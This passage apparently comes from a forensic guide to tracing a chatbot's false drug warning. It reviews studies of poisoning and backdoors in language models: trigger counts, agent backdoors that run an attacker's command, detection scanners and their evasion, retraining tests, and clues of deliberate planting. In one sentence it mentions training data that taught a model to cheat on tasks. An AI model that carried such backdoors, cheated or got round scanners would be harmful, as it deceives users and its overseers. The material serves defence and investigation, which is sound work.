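In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger followed by random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

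Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complex behaviour, in which a trigger makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Their agents operated a computer by typing commands and used models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. After pretraining on the poisoned data, each model went through three stages of clean training. The researchers counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

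| Behaviour | Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100 | No working backdoor |
| Gibberish | 250 | Working backdoor at every model size |
| Attacker's command | 250 | 0% of prompts in all five runs |
| Attacker's command | 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% of prompts in four runs |
| Attacker's command | 50,000 | 0.6% to 20.8% of prompts in three runs |
| Attacker's command | About 500,000 | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, depending on the trigger |

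The 10.5% is for a trigger made of rare characters, and the 92.7% is for file paths containing a company's name. A file path is also harder to notice in a saved prompt than a string of rare characters.

The two studies tested different behaviours at different stages. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish during pretraining, whereas the agents' backdoor had to survive the later training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. So 250 documents may not be enough for every kind of backdoor. The pretraining data for Apertus, an openly documented family of models, included 50 planted conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make the models answer in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found no reliable trigger in early tests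 of the released models, possibly because there were so few examples.

Neither study tested a false factual claim, so the number of pages needed to plant the velorin warning behind a trigger is unknown. Forty pages would be fewer than the 100 that failed to produce gibberish.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that an investigator who tests only the base model could miss a backdoor that came from its pretraining data. Before the later training, two of the three largest models with the file-path trigger produced the command on fewer than 5% of prompts, and the third did so on 85%. After the first stage of clean fine-tuning, the average was 92%. The clean training had taught the models the conversation format in which the backdoor could appear. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the backdoor either, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones.

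### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected output to an input that causes it:

1. Choose the output, here "liver failure".
2. Add a few random tokens, t, to a set of ordinary questions about drugs, x₁ to xₘ.
3. Use gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the output more probable, and swap in the best ones.
4. Repeat until the average of log p(liver failure | xⱼ, t) over all the questions stops rising.
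5. Do the same for control outputs such as "kidney damage".

The model may have a backdoor if two or three tokens are enough to produce "liver failure" after almost any question, while the control outputs need much longer strings. Without the controls, the result would be weak evidence, because a long enough string of odd tokens can push many clean models towards a chosen answer.

The investigator already knows the backdoor's output from the incident, while an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does has to guess the output or try many. Finding the trigger is still hard, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers and gradients are only a rough guide to which token to try next. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based methods in one public competition recovered only about 16% of the triggers in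 Pythia models, no better than sampling sentences at random.

The largest effort to build such scanners was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. It focused on finished models because organisations often use models whose training data they cannot see. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Trigger inversion also took the most computation.

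TrojAI started with other kinds of model, such as image classifiers, and could not begin work on large language models until Meta released LLaMA's weights in February 2023. Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about these models. They conclude that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. They also found that methods that worked for images often failed for text and needed substantial changes.

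### Statistics on the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's parameters, with little or no need to run the model. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast, and most accurate on small models when the analyst had clean models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Khilar, in a paper from November 2026, uses weight analysis to find the trigger itself. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for "formulary", the change should act unusually strongly on that token. The raw scores are misleading, because fine-tuning tends to change the same directions in a model whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced token rankings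 with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models.

Suppose "the" scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 11.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "formulary" scores 8 in the suspect model and averages 3 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 10, so it ranks first despite its lower raw score.

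In tests on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". An investigator could then try likely phrases containing that word. But the task was artificial, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. The backdoor also still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the part of the model that makes it work.

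*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looked for the behaviour a backdoor causes instead of its trigger. The backdoor made a coding model with 270 million parameters send web requests to the wrong address. A script summarised the weight changes as a one-page list of the tokens they affected most, and a language model read this list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones.

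The same method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA add-ons, known as adapters. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Bulut got better results with a much simpler test, which ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more probable. From that list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. An investigator who can run the model safely should try this test first.

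### Leaked training text

Models memorise some of their training text, so a poisoned model may reproduce a poisoned example, including the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner based on this. The scanner prompts the model under hundreds of sampling settings and collects its output. It then tests candidate triggers from that output by measuring how they change the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. Triggers tend to attract an unusual amount of attention.

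Khilar reports that this scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false positives. Investigators don't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance, so the scanner would suit a case in which nobody saved the prompt. However, it depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text.

Later tests suggest this often fails. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of the extraction step on backdoored models with 4 billion parameters. They sampled 2,000 texts from each model and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. Each trigger's highest-ranked token placed between 2,950th and 71,744th. They did not test the whole scanner, which also checks the candidates.

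Topic-based triggers are even less likely to appear in a model's freely generated text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) let a model with a topic-based backdoor generate 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, an investigator would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing one related to the backdoor, and a single text about elderly patients would hardly look suspicious.

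### Comparison with another model

If the base model is available, the investigator can also examine what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods for doing this in November 2026. They built five backdoors and scored each method by how highly it ranked words describing the hidden behaviour.

The simplest method, Diff Mining, gives both models 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does. One backdoor made the model bring up whales in 94% of answers with the trigger and in none without it. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first, because fine-tuning had made the word slightly more probable everywhere. A chatbot with a hidden warning about velorin might likewise give "liver failure" a slightly higher probability in ordinary answers, although it never writes the words there.

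The most accurate method compared weights by breaking the changes in each layer into their main directions and translating each direction into the words it made more probable. A word describing the behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 test settings. However, the poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Forty bad answers among 10,000 would be only 0.4%, and the main directions might then reflect only the legitimate training.

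These methods reveal the behaviour, which someone investigating a known false answer already knows. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore designed another method that looks for tokens the changed weights respond to. It ranked part of the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but only 112th and 811th for the other two.

A base model is a poor comparison if the poisoned text was in the pretraining data, because the base model may have the same backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, needs only a clean public model, which they call the anchor:

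1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger.
2. Record the suspect model's internal activity on each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activity on those prompts closely matches.
4. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure where they still differ.

For a prompt x, one of the two scores is

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))),

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activity of the two models at layer l. The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but has no chance to learn what it does when the trigger appears, so the score should jump there.

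The score also rises for prompts close to the trigger, so the method is useful when the trigger is a topic. One backdoor responded to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. The Harry Potter group scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.74 above. For velorin, an investigator could score groups of prompts about different drugs, wards and types of patient, then read the highest-scoring groups.

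For all eight backdoored models, relevant groups of prompts ranked well above chance. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any broad collection to include such prompts. The method gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no neighbouring topics. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

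### Internal features

Once an investigator has a candidate trigger, sparse autoencoders can show how the model responds to it internally by breaking the model's activity into separate features. In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues used them on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. They looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features perfectly separated the prompts with the trigger from the other text.

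Switching these features off usually left the model writing French, so most of them did not control the behaviour. The exceptions were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In one test, removing selected features there reduced the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. An investigator could do the same with "ward formulary", comparing questions that contain the phrase with ordinary questions about liver damage. If switching off a few features stops the warning only when the phrase is present, that is evidence that the phrase is a trigger.

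The method is much weaker if the investigator does not know the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text without the triggers, they still found features for French and German, but not the route from the trigger to the change of language. The investigator would probably see only a feature for liver failure, which any medical chatbot might have.

### False alarms and natural triggers

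Clean models can have triggers too. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses nobody planted. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may start to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. A chatbot might likewise learn that "boxed warning" usually comes before a description of serious harm, and then predict liver failure for any drug when the phrase appears. Trigger inversion could return "boxed warning", and the phrase would produce the false prediction every time the investigator tried it.

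The investigator can test the phrase on the invented drug pairs. A general shortcut should affect the model's answers about many of them, while a trigger planted to discredit velorin might affect only its answers about velorin. The investigator should also run the same scan on clean models with similar training. If those models also respond to the phrase, the response is weak evidence of an attack. Even a trigger found in only one model might have come from an innocent quirk of its data.

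Petrowitsch and colleagues show why control models must closely resemble the suspect model. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the three backdoors whose triggers their method found, it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls. Training had made the models sensitive to the words, whether or not those words changed the answer. If a company's clean fine-tuning data often mentions "ward formulary", this method could flag the phrase for that reason alone.

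Differences in how companies train their models can also cause false alarms. Khilar's first version of a detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models because their training settings differed from those of the comparison models. A version that corrected for the overall size of the changes flagged none, but six models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Haselhorst and colleagues found a modest signal on politically sensitive topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in a DeepSeek model. They stress that their comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

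The company may even have requested the conditional behaviour. In Bulut's tests, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 models when the description of the fine-tuning said the change of web address was intended. The investigator should therefore ask the developer for the instructions behind each stage of fine-tuning.

Bulut tested enough clean models to estimate how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. The scan flagged 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones. If 1 in 100 fine-tuned models had this kind of backdoor, about 28% of flagged models would have one. If only 1 in 1,000 did, about 4% would. A backdoor is already more likely when a model's answer changes with one phrase, so a flag in such a case is more likely to be correct than one from routine screening.

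### What a clean scan can rule out

With the same error rates, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion of a backdoor to about 4%. This applies only to the kind of backdoor and fine-tuning that Bulut tested. The scan found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters, so a clean result for an adapter would leave the suspicion at about 20%. In tests, attackers who knew how a scanner worked evaded several of the methods described here.

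Khilar summarises the main proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Other researchers extended this kind of result to image models. For one class of deep networks, they proved that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

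All these proofs concern an attacker who constructs the weights, such as a dishonest company that supplies the model. They do not cover someone who can only publish web pages and wait for a developer to train on them. According to Khilar, Kaneko argues that this second attacker can only use triggers that a model can learn from examples, and that anything learnable in this way can also be reconstructed from the weights. That argument doesn't provide a scanner that works on a large chatbot, but it gives some reason to keep looking for a trigger if the training data is under suspicion. A clean scan cannot rule out a trigger planted by the company that supplied the weights.

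## Remove the suspect data and train again

Corpus searches, influence scores and trigger scans can all turn up suspect text. A more direct test of whether that text caused the false statement is to compare the chatbot with a counterfactual model trained without that text. The investigator puts the velorin question to both models many times and subtracts:

effect = P(liver failure | trained with the pages) − P(liver failure | trained without them).

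### Removal and insertion

In a removal test, the investigator deletes the forty hoax pages, repeats the training and checks whether the liver claim disappears. In an insertion test, the investigator adds the pages to the training data of a model that doesn't make the claim and checks whether the retrained model makes it. Removal gives better evidence about the incident, but it requires the chatbot's own training data. Insertion requires only the pages and an open model that wasn't trained on them. It can show that training on the pages can produce the claim, but not that it did so in this chatbot.

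Both tests need a control. For removal, the investigator can delete forty other drug pages of similar length. For insertion, the investigator can change "liver failure" to "kidney damage" in every page. If the model then predicts kidney damage, it learned the answer from the pages.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran insertion tests on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data, choosing at random how many times each text appeared (0 to 256), and trained twin models without them. After training on 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the text. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to the pharmacist's question. For heavily repeated biographies, a model trained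 on reworded versions answered these name-only questions better than one trained on identical copies. A model might therefore learn a false claim better from forty hoax pages in different words than from forty copies of one page.

### Why removing one copy may change nothing

Suppose the chatbot predicts liver failure in 90% of its answers after training on forty copies of a page, 90% after thirty-nine, 70% after ten and 10% after none. An investigator who removed each copy on its own would see no change and conclude that none of them mattered. Removing all forty lowers the rate by 80 percentage points. The investigator should remove the whole group first, and test smaller parts of it only if the claim becomes much less common.

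The group must also be complete. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of the passages. Many of these had near-duplicates in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

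If the model still makes the liver claim after training without the forty pages, the investigator may have missed a paraphrase, a translation or a news report about the hoax. The claim may also be a default guess. Sindlinger and colleagues' models kept more than half of the facts they had learned even without the sentences that named both entities in a fact.

### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

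Full retraining is the most conclusive test, but it takes the most compute. Wei and colleagues used 7,620 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. At that rate, training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the compute per experiment by running ten experiments in one training run. They trained a model on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments altered 1.8%. A developer with ten disputed statements could likewise test them all in one run by removing all ten groups of suspect pages, provided that removing one group doesn't affect the results for another.

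The next option is to restart from a saved checkpoint and repeat only the last stage of training, as in the OLMo 2 twin experiment. A removal test then works only if all the suspect pages came after the checkpoint. An insertion test may exaggerate the pages' effect, because models remember recent text better. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised more of the added text when it appeared only in the last quarter of training than when it was spread throughout. Text that appeared only in the first quarter left no measurable memory in the final model.

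Repeating the fine-tuning takes far less computation than repeating the pretraining, about 24 GPU-hours for the larger model in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, so the investigator can run the test several times on the actual model. However, the test can't show whether pages in the pretraining data caused the false statement.

A smaller stand-in model makes it practical to repeat pretraining. The 67-million-parameter models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* each took 13 to 27 hours to train on one GPU, although a 1-billion-parameter model took Wei and colleagues 1,130 GPU-hours. The result may not hold for the chatbot. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies, so a small model might fail to learn a claim that the chatbot learned. They also found that a given number of copies has more effect in a smaller corpus, so a stand-in trained on less text might learn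 a claim that the chatbot would not. But Souly and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Nobody has established whether the effect of a false drug warning would depend on the number of copies or on their share of the data.

Unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the pages. *GUDA* (2026) uses it to estimate how an image generator would behave if a whole group of images had been left out of its training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that the word "unlearning" covers. "Untraining" removes only the effect of particular examples, while "unlearning" in the paper's narrower sense removes the whole behaviour that those examples represent.

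An investigator needs untraining, which removes only the effect of the suspect data. A method that erases every association between velorin and liver failure would make the claim disappear even if the forty pages had contributed nothing, and the investigator would wrongly blame the pages. Unlearning methods can also remove too little. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they often left memorised text in place while making the model worse. Fully checking the result requires comparing it with a model retrained without the suspect data, so unlearning is best used to choose which groups of data to test by removal and retraining.

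### Dating the claim with saved checkpoints

If the developer saved checkpoints during training, the investigator can estimate when the model learned the claim without training anything. For each checkpoint, the investigator calculates

margin = log p(liver failure | question) − log p(no known interaction | question)

and looks for a jump. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) dates a fact to the first checkpoint after which its margin stays above a threshold. The researchers set that threshold before evaluating the model, which prevents them from choosing one that gives a convenient date. If the developer also recorded the order of the data, the investigator can look up what the model read just before the jump.

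The date will be approximate because checkpoints can be far apart. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts across 105 checkpoints of an OLMo model, with the pretraining checkpoints about 14,000 steps apart. If each step used 2.1 million tokens, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, the model would train on about 29 billion tokens between checkpoints. A fact can also emerge on one task before another, so the investigator should test several forms of the question.

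The probability of a correct answer can also fall and recover during training. *LensLapse* (2026), which reads predictions from a model's internal layers, tracks the correct answer "Tokyo" through 38 checkpoints and finds it ranked first at only ten. Its probability fell to 3% at step 32,000 and recovered to 8.2% by step 143,000. An investigator with only a few checkpoints could easily mistake such a recovery for the moment the model learned the answer.

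Suspect data seen early in training can still cause a late jump, because the model may learn the claim weakly at first and become able to produce it only after further training. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that a 12-billion-parameter model kept memorising more text late in training, and that neither repeated exposure nor the growing amount of text it had seen could fully explain this.

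Fine-tuning can also bring out older knowledge. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned 100% of the medical terms it already partly knew from pretraining, compared with 60% of the others. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents surfaced mostly after clean fine-tuning. If the liver claim first appears during fine-tuning, its source could still be a page in the pretraining data.

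To test whether late data caused the jump, the investigator can restart training from the checkpoint before the jump and leave out the suspect pages that came after that checkpoint. If the jump still occurs, those pages were not necessary for it.

### How many times to repeat the training

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and usually the order of the data are random. Suppose two models are trained with the hoax pages, and one predicts liver failure in 70% of its answers and the other in 50%. If a single model trained without the pages does so in 45%, that is only weak evidence that the pages had an effect.

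In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each finished model as one draw from a range of possible models, and study how removing data changes that range. They argue that removing a single example is a valid but very noisy test, because the change is tiny compared with the differences between training runs.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ and the removal changes the average by Δ, a standard approximation for the number of runs needed on each side is

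n = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)².

If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 10 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes 16 runs with the suspect pages and 16 without. A 1-point effect takes almost 1,600 of each. For an 80-point effect, a few runs are enough, mainly to check that σ is about 10.

Pairing each retrained model with a model trained on the full data reduces the noise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, both models in a pair started with the same random weights and trained on their shared sentences in the same order. The researchers repeated this with five sets of starting weights. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used a filter to identify direct examples, left those in the data, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and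 word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon and with all five sets of weights, by a median of about 12 percentage points. If the two removals had the same effect, the chance of all five differences pointing in that direction would be 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%. With only four pairs, it would have been about 6%. The 270 models took about 5,700 GPU-hours in total, even though each was tiny by current standards.

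Five repeats are not always enough. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance between repeated runs on the same data with the variance caused by changing the data. The ratios were 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models and 3.43 for an image classifier. Even with five runs averaged for each version of the data, a ratio of 3.43 would make the measured correlation between an attribution method's predictions and the true effects 23% too low. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two runs per version. But their method also uses many versions of the data, each with a different random part removed. Removing forty pages from a huge corpus would usually have a much smaller effect, so the noise would matter more.

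The average can also hide an effect. Suppose every model trained with the pages predicts liver failure in half of its answers. Of the models trained without them, half always predict it and half never do. The average is 50% either way, yet removing the pages changed how the models behave. The investigator should report the result of every run. Even then, the results show how the pages change the likely outcome of training, while the chatbot that answered the pharmacist came from a single run.

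### When clean data is part of the cause

Some data affects a model only when combined with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

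Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the share of German answers to at most 4%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training then links German mainly to the number task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the hidden influence of the German instruction, so training links German to the name instead. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

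L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, adding the 100,000 clean lists raises L from 0.03 to 0.76. The formula doesn't explain everything, since a large enough number of poisoned lists taught another model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer in German without any clean data.

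The effect also occurred in experiments that did not hide signals in lists of numbers. Fine-tuning on 600 examples of archaic bird names made Qwen3-8B answer like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a special system prompt. Adding clean examples raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

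The language models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or a false factual claim. Nobody knows how often this happens by accident in real training data. But the result shows that a removal test can mislead, because removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones stops the German answers. An investigator who removed only the clean lists could blame harmless data, and one who trained a clean model on only the poisoned lists would wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

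The same could happen if forty fine-tuning answers contained both "ward formulary" and the liver warning, while thousands of correct answers contained neither. The investigator should train four versions of the model: with both groups, with each group alone and with neither. If the warning appears only with both, the experiment doesn't identify a single cause. The investigator can report that removing either group, with the rest of the data unchanged, stopped the warning. The investigator may still have good reason to blame the forty answers, since only they contain the falsehood, but that judgement depends on what the answers say and how they got into the data.

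## Decide whether false data was planted or an honest mistake

Retraining the chatbot without the forty velorin pages can show that they caused its false answer, but not why anyone wrote them. The calculation that changes the weights doesn't use the author's motive. If a mistaken nurse and a paid saboteur publish the same sentence, training on either copy produces the same model, all else being equal.

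Each piece of evidence changes the odds that someone planted the falsehood:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | planted) / P(evidence | honest mistake).

If the text is the same whether the false data was planted or an honest mistake, any measurement of the model is equally probable in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the measurement doesn't change the odds that the false data was planted. Influence scores and retraining can only show which pages an investigator should check for evidence of intent.

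### When a planted pattern looks natural

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that someone searching a dataset for poisoned examples cannot distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

One demonstration pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". Cats in hats exist, so it is unclear why a detector should flag the altered cat pictures. Another demonstration changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball, a natural trigger, to a picture made a model answer "tennis ball".

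Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form their own cluster inside the model. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature, measured as support for their assigned label, after training on exactly k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

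s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

In a successful attack, g is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

They tested this on eight attacks against small image classifiers, training 100,000 models per attack, normally each on a random half of the data. In seven attacks, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 0.61. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, much as removing one of forty copies of a hoax page may change nothing. Training on random 30% samples instead raised the AUROC to 0.99.

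The assumption also fails if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that such a feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to remove the planted one first. That is reasonable for someone protecting a model, but an investigator who wants to accuse an attacker needs to know where the feature came from, which its strength doesn't show.

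### Clues in the text

Some texts are hard to explain as honest mistakes. A meaningless string of characters before every warning about velorin would be suspicious, although a software fault could also insert one. An unnatural pairing would also be suspicious, such as the same drug warning in the comments under forty cake recipes.

Near-identical texts are weaker evidence, because people copy things they believe. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese state-scripted and state-promoted news with CulturaX, a public training dataset. It found 3.1 million documents in CulturaX that shared long passages with the state news, but only 12% of them came from known government or news sites. Matching text can show that forty pages have a common source without showing that the people who wrote them coordinated. Forty "patient stories"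 with different names and towns but the same dose and spelling mistake would be stronger evidence of coordination.

A careful attacker would avoid such oddities. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a Common Crawl sample. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from those pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed a standard set of filters:

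0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try planting text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed the effect of odd strings, but about two-thirds of natural-sounding false claims survived, so the planted text most likely to survive is the kind that looks most like sincere opinion.

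### Patterns that honest errors leave

| Kind of error | Usual pattern | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Words from neighbouring columns run together, and other entries in the same scan have similar faults | The image of the original page |
| Translation | The error begins in one language, often with a word that resembles the right one | The text in its original language |
| Outdated fact | Older pages agree with one another, and newer pages contradict them | The date on which the fact changed |
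| Satire read literally | The first version appears among other jokes, and the copies leave out that context | The earliest copy and the page around it |

"Vegetative electron microscopy" fits the first two rows, and the joke about glue on pizza fits the last.

The direction of the errors can also help. Software that garbled the entry for velorin would probably have garbled other entries, making some drugs look safer and others more dangerous. A competitor's campaign would make only velorin look dangerous. However, a single honest error can benefit a competitor by chance, and the competitor might copy it onto forty websites to influence chatbots. In that case, the original error would be an honest mistake and the copies would be poisoned data.

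### Records of who published what, and when

Several kinds of provenance record can help an investigator reconstruct the history of a page:

- **Publication dates** show which copy came first, but a site's owner can change them.
- **Archived crawls** are harder to fake. A capture by Common Crawl or the Internet Archive proves that the page existed by that day, and successive captures show when the false sentence appeared.
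- **Domain registrations** can connect sites. Forty medical blogs registered in one week are suspicious, although privacy services often hide the owners' names and unrelated sites may share a server.
- **Edit histories and contributor accounts** show who added a claim on sites such as Wikipedia. An account that has corrected hundreds of drug entries is more likely to have made an honest mistake than one that has written only about velorin.
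- **Dataset hashes** show whether a file has changed. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering even one character changes it.

Hashes matter most for datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the pages. Graf and colleagues describe an earlier attack that involved buying addresses on such a list, which lets the buyer change what later users download. If a page no longer matches its recorded hash and its domain has a new owner, the investigator has good reason to examine that owner.

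The most direct evidence of intent is a written plan. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, June 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. One plan for Germany set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia with Russia-friendly additions.

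The reporters used historical records of internet addresses to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address that also appears in the files. The plans are strong evidence that the agency wanted to influence AI systems. However, they don't show that any model trained on its articles, and a contractor may exaggerate what it can do for its clients.

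### The Pravda network

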